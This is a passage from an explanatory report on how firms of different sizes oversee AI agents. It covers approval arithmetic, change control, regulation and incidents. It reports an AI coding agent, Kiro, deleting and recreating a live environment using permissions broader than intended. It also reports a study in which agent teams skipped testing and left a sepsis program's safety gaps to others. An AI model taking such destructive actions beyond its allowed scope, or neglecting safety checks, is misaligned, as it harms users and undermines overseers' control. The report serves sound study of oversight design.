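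The same model applies to an agent's proposed actions. Suppose each reviewer misses a bad action 20% of the time and rejects a good one 10% of the time. If two reviewers must approve and they judge independently, a bad action passes only when both miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Both approve a good action 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the firm blocks 19% of good actions.

| Who must approve | Bad actions let through | Good actions blocked |
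|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Both of two reviewers | 4% | 19% |
| Either of two reviewers | 36% | 1% |

A large firm can become a polyarchy by accident. If the security team refuses an employee's request to let an agent into the customer database, and he can then ask the data team, he needs only one of them to say yes. If each team alone would stop 80% of bad requests, together they stop 64%. More departments make this worse unless the firm decides which of them makes the final decision.

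Requiring both approvals also blocks more good actions and takes more reviews. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are bad. One reviewer lets two bad actions through and blocks 99 good ones. With a second reviewer, 0.4 bad actions get through on average, but 188 good ones are blocked. The second reviewer therefore stops 1.6 more bad actions and blocks 89 more good ones, or about 56 good actions blocked for each bad one stopped. The firm also has to pay for nearly 900 more reviews, since the second reviewer sees everything the first approved.

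Requiring two approvals is well worth it when a bad action could delete every order in the database and wrongly blocked actions only have to wait until the afternoon. It makes no sense for file searches, and a firm that requires two approvals for everything also gives busy employees a reason to run an agent where the reviewers can't see it.

*Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) treats the number of reviewers as a choice that weighs the gains from more evaluation against its cost. With the error rates above, a third required approval would let through 0.8% of bad actions and block 27% of good ones. Sah (1991) points out that the engineering theorem for building a completely reliable system from unreliable components, properly arranged, requires an infinite number of them, which an economist has to count as an infinite cost.

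The 4% figure also assumes that the two reviewers judge independently, which is hard to arrange. The second reviewer normally sees that the first has approved, and he may defer to her because it's late or because she is good at her job. If he copies her decision half the time and judges independently otherwise, 12% of bad actions pass (half of 20% plus half of 4%), and his review stops only half as many bad actions as it would if he always judged independently.

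The first reviewer may also relax because she knows someone else will look. If each reviewer now misses 45% of bad actions, about 20% (0.45 × 0.45) get past both, the same share as with one attentive reviewer.

### When extra checkers relax

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less safe, for three reasons. An added guard might be a terrorist's accomplice and defeat the others, an example of a *common-mode error*, a fault that disables several safeguards together. Guards might shirk because they count on their colleagues. Managers who feel well protected might take more risks.

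All three can also occur in supervising agents. Two reviewing agents built on the same model may miss the same errors. Two human reviewers may each leave the hard part to the other. A manager who knows that the risk department will check an agent may ask for wider permissions than she would have dared to use without that check.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that how much harm the shirking does depends on an assumption. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everybody's effectiveness. Bunn tried two gentler versions, in which each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. If any one guard can stop an attack and their failures are independent, *n* guards who are each effective with probability *p* stop it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*:

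| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn found the multiplying versions more plausible because many facilities employ many guards, and the people running them evidently don't think the sixth guard makes all six useless. But no public data showed which curve was right. The second guard helps in all three columns. The columns differ in how soon additional guards stop helping, so Sagan's argument counts more against a long chain of approvals than against a second signature.

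*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's argument in a computer simulation and found support for two of his three mechanisms. Common-mode errors could make added guards counterproductive, and shirking both wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse. The simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions, so it can't establish how much real people shirk.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Partners who expected the researchers to judge only the team's result each made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined score was no better than one person's. When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, each checked about as well as someone working alone, and the pair together did better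 than one person.

In the two-approval example, a 25% fall in detection would mean each reviewer catches 60% of bad actions instead of 80%. If their misses were independent, the pair would then let 16% through, slightly better than the 20% that one attentive reviewer would miss. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the pairs in the experiment did no better than individuals. But people in a laboratory have less at stake than a risk officer with a career to protect.

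Conte and Jacobs, in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, likewise found that a backup can make people feel more or less accountable in an error-checking task, depending on the backup's status. The backup can also be a machine. Robohub reported on an experiment in which people who thought they were teamed with a robot found fewer quality faults than people working alone. The work lasted about 90 minutes, and Linda Onnasch, one of the researchers, expected motivation to fall much more in long, routine shifts with little feedback. A person who reviews only what an automated filter has passed is in a similar position.

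Firms can test how attentive their reviewers are. Bunn recommended using mock attacks on nuclear sites, designed by outsiders, to measure how guard forces of different sizes perform. A firm that deploys agents can similarly slip harmless but obviously wrong requests into a reviewer's queue. If she approves 10 out of 50, she misses about 20%, give or take 11 percentage points. Telling each reviewer her own result also gives her the individual feedback that made pairs worthwhile in the monitoring experiment. A large firm can run enough of these tests in a week to compare teams, while a small firm with two part-time reviewers might need months.

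### Agents that leave safety to each other

People in groups often do less than they would alone because each assumes that someone else will act, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behavior in teams made up entirely of AI agents. A project-manager agent divided a programming job into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. The researchers compared the result with what a single agent built. They tested five of Anthropic's models, typically with about 30 runs for each arrangement.

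In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They had records of 400 synthetic patients, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of whom 28 had sepsis. The instructions set two goals: catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both, so the agents had to choose between patients' lives and the budget. Catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each, and even if the other 73 were discharged at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445.

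Teams of agents gave more weight to the budget than lone agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, so a deployer can't infer from one task how a team of the same agents will behave on another.

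Another model read the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they noticed fewer missed cases. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem and more likely to treat it as someone else's. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and lone agents. The link was much weaker for the news recommender.

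Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap in ways that any manager would recognize. They had agents review each other's work, gave every coder an instruction to take personal responsibility for safety, and told coders to report concerns to the project manager. None of this reliably worked. It helped more to make one coder the *safety lead*, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file in it, and to have the project manager write a document setting out what safety required. The estimates for the sepsis task, averaged over the models, were:

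| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 62% |

The lead and the document seem to have worked differently. The lead made it more likely that an agent would test the program and repair it. The document didn't change that likelihood, and probably just made each coder more cautious about its own part. The lead alone had uneven results with two of the five models. Together they were the most reliable on both programming tasks, though with one model they only partly closed the gap on the news recommender.

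The subjects were AI agents from one company's model family, with no careers or colleagues to worry about, so the numbers don't transfer to a risk department. The pattern resembles the monitoring experiment, where people also checked less when they shared the job. In both cases, adding checkers helped less than making somebody answerable for the result. That favors a register that names one owner for each agent over a form that six people sign.

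It also weakens the case for large firms a little. A four-person company that runs a team of agents can appoint one agent as safety lead to test the whole program, for the price of some extra computing, instead of hiring a fifth employee. The lead will share the blind spots of a team built on the same model, and nobody can hold it to account, so the company still needs a person to answer for the program.

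### What small firms can use instead

Independent staff are expensive for a small firm mainly because even one or two hires are a large share of its workforce. One risk officer and one internal auditor would add 20% to the headcount of a ten-person company and 0.2% to that of a company with 1,000. Hardly any ten-person company will hire them, so in that sense only larger firms can afford independent checkers. Accountants faced this problem long before AI and developed *compensating controls*, substitute safeguards for firms with too few people to separate duties.

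The best-known advice comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of American accounting and finance associations that publishes a widely used framework for internal control. In its 2006 guidance for smaller public companies, COSO suggests that where one employee has to handle several incompatible jobs, a manager should read detailed transaction reports, check selected transactions against the original documents, count stock or equipment against the records, and review the account reconciliations.

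The owner of an online shop can do the equivalent by reading the list of refunds each week, checking a few against the customers' emails and comparing the agent's total with the bank statement. The list should come directly from the payment company, because if the agent prepares it, the agent is reporting on itself.

This review happens after the money has gone, so the owner also needs to limit how much the agent can refund between reviews. If the payment company's settings cap the agent at $50 per refund and $500 a day, it can wrongly refund at most $3,500 in a week, even if nobody is paying attention. The cap reduces the *blast radius*, the damage that a mistaken action can do before someone contains it. It doesn't prevent harm that involves no payment, such as a rude email to every customer, which can't be taken back.

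Software can enforce some separations too. A code-hosting service can block the release of a change until a second person approves it, and a database can give the agent a copy to work on without access to the original. An automated filter may be a better second checker than a person. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, the automated check let through 11% of them. Adding the human testers, who were far less reliable, would have cut that only to about 9.5% if their misses were unrelated to the check's. A founder who already has a good filter therefore gains little by also hiring someone to approve the agent's commands.

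The owner can also pay outsiders for a few hours of independent checking. An outside accountant can compare refunds with orders every month, and an IT contractor can hold the only password for deleting the backups. This works less well if the contractor who set up the agent also reviews its permissions, because he is then checking his own work, as the owner would be. A contractor with fifty other clients also may not answer the phone at midnight.

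Vendors make many of these choices. British government research found that most businesses using agents had bought them ready-made, although the survey included few businesses that used agents. A buyer who never opens the settings in effect lets the vendor decide what the agent may do without asking for approval. This can be an improvement, because the vendor employs security specialists and the buyer probably doesn't, but it also exposes thousands of small firms to any mistake the vendor makes.

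Compensating controls leave two gaps. The first is that the owner can override them, as COSO's guidance warns a dominant manager in a small company can do. An owner who has capped refunds at $50 can raise the cap on a busy afternoon. Nobody in the firm is in a position to object, and an outside accountant won't see the change until the end of the month.

Small firms also have less cover when people are unavailable. Bunn noted that a small guard force may have too few people for a two-person rule, under which nobody handles a critical task alone. Suppose each qualified reviewer is available 80% of the time, independently of the others. A firm with two reviewers will have both available 64% of the time, while a firm with five will have at least two available more than 99% of the time. More than a third of the time, the smaller firm must either delay urgent repairs or make an exception to its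 rule, and most founders with a broken checkout will make the exception.

### How legal duties vary with size

Lawmakers have to decide how far to accept such substitutes. The European Union's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for *high-risk* uses, such as ranking job applicants or assessing whether someone can repay a loan. For these uses, *Article 26* of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An agent that repairs a checkout would not normally count as high-risk.

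That duty has no exemption for small firms, but it doesn't require the overseer to be independent. activeMind.legal's *Article 26* includes a clause that lets deployers organize their own resources for oversight. A company with four employees that uses an agent to rank job applicants can therefore name its owner as the overseer, if she is competent to do it. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, even if the deployer is a small security company.

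The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for uses like hiring and lending to December 2, 2027, but it did not change Article 26. Most of its relief for smaller companies goes to *providers*, the firms that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name. Smaller providers may use a simplified form for technical documents and scale their quality management to their size. The regulation also softened a duty for deployers of all sizes, who must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but needn't guarantee any particular level of it.

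Small deployers face lower maximum fines. The ordinary maximum for breaching the Article 26 duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is the lower of the two, and the July amendment extended this rule to "small mid-caps". Steptoe, a law firm, describes these as having fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet below a set limit. A firm with a turnover of €4 million risks at most €120,000. A company with 800 staff and a turnover of €200 million risks up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover, a larger share than a small firm or a very large one could lose.

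Small deployers may find it easier to meet the duty than to prove they have met it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that firms assume an organizational chart is enough to show who oversees a system. A register entry recording the overseer's name, training and power to stop the agent would be much better evidence, and an owner could write it in perhaps an hour.

Colorado's legislature went further toward exempting small deployers in the AI law it passed in 2024. The law would have excused firms with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees from writing a risk-management program and their own impact assessments if they didn't train the system on their own data, used it as its developer intended, and passed the developer's assessment on to consumers. In effect, the developer would have done part of the work of a large firm's risk department. The legislature postponed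 the law in 2025 before any firm had to comply, so that version produced no evidence about how well small deployers manage with the developer's assessment.

American bank supervisors have treated size more as a matter of degree. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance asking banks to have informed, objective people challenge their models, such as those used to price loans. In October 2025 the Comptroller's office told community banks, which it defined as those with up to $30 billion in assets, that they needn't validate every model every year and could match the effort to their risks and the complexity of their models. A bank near that limit can employ thousands of people and can easily afford an independent reviewer.

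## Change control: do formal approvals prevent failures?

*Change control* is the procedure by which people propose, review, approve, release and, if necessary, reverse a change to a working system. Companies disagreed about how many people should approve a change long before they had AI agents. Large firms usually have more change control, so if it prevents failures, they already have a tool for supervising agents that small firms would have to build. The evidence that it prevents failures is fairly good for checks by a colleague and for automated tests, but poor for requiring a committee to approve every change.

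### From request to rollback

Suppose a retailer wants to change how its website calculates delivery charges. In a large firm the procedure might go like this:

1. A developer files a request that describes the change, the reason for it and the systems it affects.
2. Someone rates the risk. The firm may have approved small text corrections in advance, while a change to the checkout needs its own review. If the checkout is down, an emergency procedure lets staff act first and finish the paperwork later.
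3. Somebody else approves or refuses the change. In *peer review*, that person is another developer, who reads the code. In a heavier process, a *change advisory board*, a committee of managers and specialists from outside the team, considers the request at a regular meeting.
4. Staff release the new version in stages, perhaps to one server or 1% of customers first.
5. They watch orders, errors and complaints.
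6. If something goes wrong, they perform a *rollback*, which means restoring the previous version.

A peer reviewer and an approval board can catch different mistakes. The reviewer may notice that the new code charges the customer twice when an order arrives in two parcels. The board probably won't read the code, but a member may know that the warehouse is replacing its software on the night of the release.

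### One server out of eight

On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a faulty release. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) sets out what happened. (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates American financial markets.)

Knight was updating the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The update also reused the switch that had once started Power Peg, so that it would now start the new function. Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded and stop when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the program and never retested Power Peg without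 it.

Knight installed the update in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check for this system, although other groups in the firm had written procedures. The staged release didn't expose the mistake, presumably because orders using the switch only began to arrive on August 1. That morning seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

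Knight's monitoring failed too. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the program sending the orders. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and its technicians tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they rolled back the new code on the seven healthy servers, which then began running Power Peg as well.

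The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have prevented Knight's loss. This supports peer review more than approval by a board. A board would have seen a request to update eight servers, which was what Knight meant to do. A very good board might have objected to reusing the switch, but only someone who looked at the servers could have found that one was missing the new code.

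Knight did have formal oversight. Its compliance department had compiled an inventory of controls and written procedures for reviewing them, and its chief executive had signed an annual certificate. None of those reviews covered what would happen if the order program itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, and it responded by fixing that particular fault. The firm later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying the findings.

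### What the DORA surveys found

The Knight case shows how much a missing check can cost, but one disaster can't establish whether approvals prevent failures in general. The largest body of evidence comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research program that is now part of Google Cloud. DORA surveys software professionals about how their teams work and about four measures of delivery: how long a finished change takes to reach users, how often the team releases, how quickly it restores service after a failure, and what share of its changes fail. It then tests statistically which practices go with which results. By the *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019), the program had six years of data from over 31,000 people.

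*Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reported that teams needing approval from an outside board or manager released less often and took longer to deliver changes and recover from failures, but their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. Teams that sent only high-risk changes for outside approval did neither better nor worse than average. Teams that used peer review had higher performance, as did teams with no approval process. This last result is weak evidence for abolishing review, because "performance" here mostly meant speed, and teams without approvals can be expected to be fast.

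The 2019 survey had a similar result. According to DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, formal review from outside the team was associated with worse software delivery, and the researchers found no evidence that it lowered the failure rate. DORA recommends that a colleague review each change while the team is still working on it, with automated tests to catch faults early. This still satisfies separation of duties. DORA would keep the board, but have it coordinate teams and settle questions such as whether an early launch is worth the risk. Teams also did better when their members clearly understood how to get a change approved, even if the process stayed the same.

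This evidence warrants caution because DORA recruits respondents through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, not by random sampling, and respondents estimate their own teams' failure rates. *State Of Dev Ops Report*, a summary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, gives the 2019 report's failure rates as 46–60% for the worst group and under 15% for the best. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) collected data from financial firms about their 2019 changes and found that only 1.6% caused an incident, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The two sources probably define failure differently, but their figures are so far apart that neither is a safe guide to how often changes fail in an ordinary company.

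The surveys also can't show whether the board or the poor record came first. A company may create a board because of a bad outage, and DORA itself warns that firms often respond to problems by adding approvals. The respondents also mostly build software, where a rollback can undo a bad release in minutes, whereas restoring Knight's code could not reverse its 4 million trades.

The FCA's review partly supports DORA. Changes that firms rated as major caused incidents at a rate of 3.8%, even though they were the most likely to go to a board. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that boards approved more than 90% of the major changes the FCA looked at, and that some boards had never rejected one. This doesn't prove that those boards were useless, because developers may fix weak proposals beforehand if they know a board will read them. The FCA's own guess,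 according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*, was that boards did more to keep changes from conflicting with each other than to inspect them.

But Regulation Tomorrow reported that the FCA also found higher success rates at firms whose governance arrangements had been in place longer. Forrester's *The New Change Management* describes a similar split in Forrester's own research, where effective change management correlated strongly with better availability, but sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability or failure rates. Formal change control may well help, as long as it doesn't require a committee to review every change.

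### How waiting makes releases riskier

DORA attributes the boards' poor results to changes piling up while they await approval. Suppose a team finishes five changes a day, each with an independent 1% chance of containing a serious fault. If the team releases every evening, about 5% of its releases contain a fault (1 − 0.99^5). If it must wait for a board that meets every two weeks, it releases fifty changes together, and 39% of its releases contain at least one fault (1 − 0.99^50).

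Faults are equally frequent in both cases, at about one every twenty working days, but they are harder to repair after a large release. After a small release, staff have five changes to check, all from that day. After a large one they have fifty, some written two weeks earlier by people who are now busy with something else. Rolling back the large release would also remove 49 changes that work, so managers may hesitate to order it. Changes released together can also conflict with each other, and fifty changes make 1,225 possible pairs, compared with 10 for five changes.

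Defenders of boards can also use this arithmetic to answer DORA. If respondents count failed releases, a team with large batches will report a high failure rate even when its code is no worse. If a board catches half of all faults, 22% of fortnightly releases still fail, compared with 5% for a team that releases daily with no board, even though half as many faults reach customers. A board can therefore be catching faults even when the failure rate looks no better. But the firm still has two weeks' delay and a harder search for the cause each time something breaks.

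The problem grows with the amount of code. If agents let the same team finish 25 changes a day and the board still meets every two weeks, each release contains 250 changes and has a 92% chance of including a fault. With daily releases, the chance would be 22% per release.

DORA's later surveys suggest that something like this is happening. In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in a team's AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in the stability of its releases, and its researchers suspected that AI was making batches larger. In the 2025 survey, which had nearly 5,000 responses, AI use was associated with faster delivery but still with less stability. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report in which four in five organizations had suffered outages because of AI code. That figure is of limited use because it counts a firm with one short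 outage the same as a firm with fifty, and it includes no comparison with outages caused by people.

Peer review also gets harder as the volume of code grows, because someone has to read it. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software, 96% did not fully trust AI code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to the shared code. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites the survey alongside an analyst's complaint about "lazy engineering" by developers under pressure to deliver faster. DORA's finding in favor of peer review comes from 2018 and 2019, when colleagues wrote most of the code and could produce it only as fast as they could type.

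### Changes without a change request

A system with an agent in it changes between releases, but change control is designed for systems that don't. The retailer's refund agent alters customers' balances all day without a release. A board can approve the agent's installation and still know nothing about the refunds it later issues. A coding agent can also cause damage before it proposes any change, as in the checkout example.

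An agent's behavior can also change without any action by the retailer, because the vendor has updated the model. Firms had trouble with this kind of change before they used agents. The Full FX's *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change* lists poor visibility of third parties' changes among the prime causes of failure in the FCA's review. The retailer can treat each new model version as a separate change request. Where the vendor allows it, the retailer stays on a fixed version and keeps, say, 200 old refund cases with known correct answers. Before switching, staff run the new version on these cases and read any that it decides differently. A shop with one employee could do this in an afternoon, but it would have to know that the update was coming.

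Permissions cause a third difficulty. A firm may give a senior engineer very broad access because it trusts her judgment and she seldom uses most of that access. An agent running under her account gets the same access, even though those reasons don't apply to it.

A firm can approve the limits within which an agent acts instead of approving each action separately. Approving each action is not a reliable safeguard, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment often approved a dangerous command. Under approved limits, the refund agent needs no permission for a $30 refund, but raising its cap from $50 to $500 requires a request, a risk rating, a reviewer and a way to undo the change. The amount of reviewing then depends on how often the firm changes the limits, which might be twice a year, rather than on how often the agent acts.

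*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) develops this idea in detail, proposing that each agent get a temporary lease for one task. The lease specifies what the agent may read, which tools it may use, which decisions it may make, how much it may spend, when its authority expires and how someone can revoke it. An agent without a task has almost no authority. Zhu, an independent researcher, has built a prototype but tried it only in small tests, so it is unknown whether the design works in a busy company.

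Zhu insists that software outside the model must enforce the lease, since the agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt. Josh Epstein of Coder made the same case at Amazon's cloud conference, according to *Agentic coding needs governance below the model, Coder says* (Anthony, 2026). Epstein has a commercial interest, since Coder sells tools for running coding agents. But Knight's $2 million limit is a decent argument for his position, because staff knew the limit, or could have looked it up, and the orders still went out.

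Limits still have to be the right ones. A reviewer who approves a role without noticing everything it allows has approved all of it.

### Amazon's agents and Amazon's outages

Amazon has some of the world's most experienced software operators, but it still had trouble with limits that were too loose. Much of the public evidence for this comes from leaked documents and anonymous employees, and Amazon disputes important parts of it.

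The first case concerns Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their AWS spending, was interrupted in one of the division's 39 regions. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, deal with a problem, and that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. A senior employee called this outage and a second one "small but entirely foreseeable", in a remark that The Stack repeated.

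Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the event was extremely limited and no customer had contacted it about the interruption, and it called the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorization by default. TechTarget pointed out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted anything.

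Both accounts describe the same two gaps in oversight. A role had more access than anyone intended, and no second person had to agree before the damage was done. Amazon is right that an engineer with that role could have deleted the same system, but its statement doesn't address whether an engineer would have chosen to do so while fixing a fault.

After the incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Before then, its AI tools had the same permissions as their operators and did not need peer review, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The Stack noted that AWS had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by agents as well as people. If it covers only people, it would not apply to the kind of access involved in the incident.

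The second case is Amazon's shopping site, which a different part of the company runs. In early March 2026, the site had four high-severity incidents in one week (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). One kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. An internal document for a meeting about the outages first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed that reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

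NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, gave figures for two of the outages:

| | March 2 | March 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Wrong delivery times at checkout | Shoppers couldn't complete purchases |
| Reported cause | Partly Amazon's AI assistant, Q | A change released without the formal documentation and approval process |
| Lost orders | 120,000 | 6.3 million |

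If these figures are right, the outage that involved an AI tool was much smaller than the other. The larger outage happened because someone bypassed change control, a problem that long predates AI agents.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, announced 90 days of "controlled friction" on about 335 critical systems. Two people had to review each change, engineers had to record it in an approval tool, and it had to pass automated reliability checks. Treadwell also promised longer-lasting safeguards, some fixed rules and some agents.

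Amazon objected to much of the coverage. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools, when an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. It also denied that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, a rule that Rogelberg (2026) described in *‘Proceed with caution’*. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and the denial. The two are compatible because the reset covered all changes to certain important systems, while the rule Amazon denied would have covered AI-assisted changes to any system.

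Sorting changes by the importance of the system they affect is a better policy than a rule about AI-written code. Engineers might not always admit to using AI, and such a rule would not have covered the wiki incident, which involved no AI-written code.

The 90 days should have ended around June 2026. Amazon doesn't appear to have published any comparison of outages before and after, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the friction worked or how much it delayed work. The company has since changed a different part of its policy. Before the AWS interruption came to light, its leaders had set a goal that 80% of developers use AI tools weekly. Moore (2026) reported in *Amazon warns engineers just using more AI doesn't make them more productive* that Amazon told its engineers in October 2026 that using more AI doesn't by itself make them more productive. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon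 rewrites its software engineering playbook* that the company's revised job guidelines now emphasize results for customers over the amount of AI an engineer uses. This change may improve safety as much as a second reviewer would, because an engineer with a usage target has a reason to give an agent work that she would otherwise do herself.

### Second thoughts about automatic release

Other companies may also have become more cautious in 2026. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. In July, 75% of respondents whose organizations use autonomous agents said they let automated tests alone approve some changes to live systems, or were building toward that within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20%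 to 42%.

The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organizations with such agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and this sample wasn't random, because VentureBeat's readers and panel members chose to take part. The July and August groups were also separate, so some of the fall may only reflect who answered. For example, more of the August respondents made the final decisions on buying AI. But the fall also appears among those decision-makers alone, from 88% to 61%, which makes it harder to dismiss. The 56% also combines current practice with intentions. Only 32% already allowed unreviewed changes, and only for particular low-risk agents or changes.

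Failures after testing help explain the caution. Of the respondents whose organizations test agents before release, 61% had seen an agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. DORA's advice relies heavily on automated tests, which work well when a team knows the correct output but are harder to write for everything an agent might do.

### Rules that help people do the work

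*Two Types of Bureaucracy* (1996), by management scholars Paul Adler and Bryan Borys, suggests an explanation for such mixed results. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether formal rules frustrate employees or help them. Adler and Borys argued that this depends on the kind of rule. *Coercive* rules are meant to force compliance from people whom the rule-makers don't trust. *Enabling* rules record what has worked before, so that people can do the job and deal with problems.

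Adler and Borys identified four features that separate enabling rules from coercive ones. Under enabling rules, workers can repair a procedure when it breaks down, without waiting for a superior. They understand the reasons for each step and can see how their own work affects the rest of the organization. They can also depart from the rule when the situation calls for it, and the organization treats the departure as something to learn from.

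A rule that no agent may touch the live customer database can be coercive or enabling. In the coercive version, an engineer fills in a form, waits two weeks and is refused without a reason. In the enabling version, she gets a realistic test copy within minutes and a note explaining that an agent once deleted real orders. In an emergency, she can open the live database for one hour, which alerts a colleague. Every month the team reviews how often people did this and whether the rule needs changing. The enabling version probably takes up more pages, so counting documents, as the Aston researchers did, would rate it as more bureaucratic.

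Knight lacked enabling rules in particular. A checklist for the eighth server or an instruction on when to disconnect would have helped its technicians, while the chief executive's certificate was of no use to them. DORA's finding that teams do better when they understand the approval process also fits the theory. So does Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020), which found the most effective change management at firms that automated more, had less rigid approvals and gave employees more say in the process. However, both companies sell automation software, and people may simply think better of a process they helped design. Nobody has tested the distinction on the oversight of agents. Still, it explains more of the evidence than the amount of procedure does, since long-established governance was associated with fewer failures in the FCA's data, while approval boards did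 little for the teams in DORA's.

Larger firms tend to have more rules, but size doesn't determine what kind of rules a firm writes. The founder of a small firm can also write a coercive rule, such as "no agents", and her staff may respond by using an agent without telling her.

Amazon's March 5 outage is harder to classify because the published accounts don't establish why the engineer didn't follow the approval process. If the engineer went around the process because it was slow or confusing, requiring a second reviewer and more documentation gives the next engineer a stronger reason to do the same. If the engineer didn't know about the process, a block in the release software would fix the problem without adding paperwork.

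## High reliability organizations and whether ordinary firms can copy them

A firm that can roll back a bad release can learn by trial and error, but this is too dangerous for an organization whose first serious error might kill people. A *high reliability organization* (HRO) runs a hazardous, complex operation with far fewer serious failures than one would expect. The best-known examples are huge and bureaucratic, but researchers traced much of their reliability to small groups of people who watched each other's work and could stop it without asking permission. Their record therefore doesn't necessarily mean that large firms are better placed to supervise agents.

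### Watching aircraft carriers at sea

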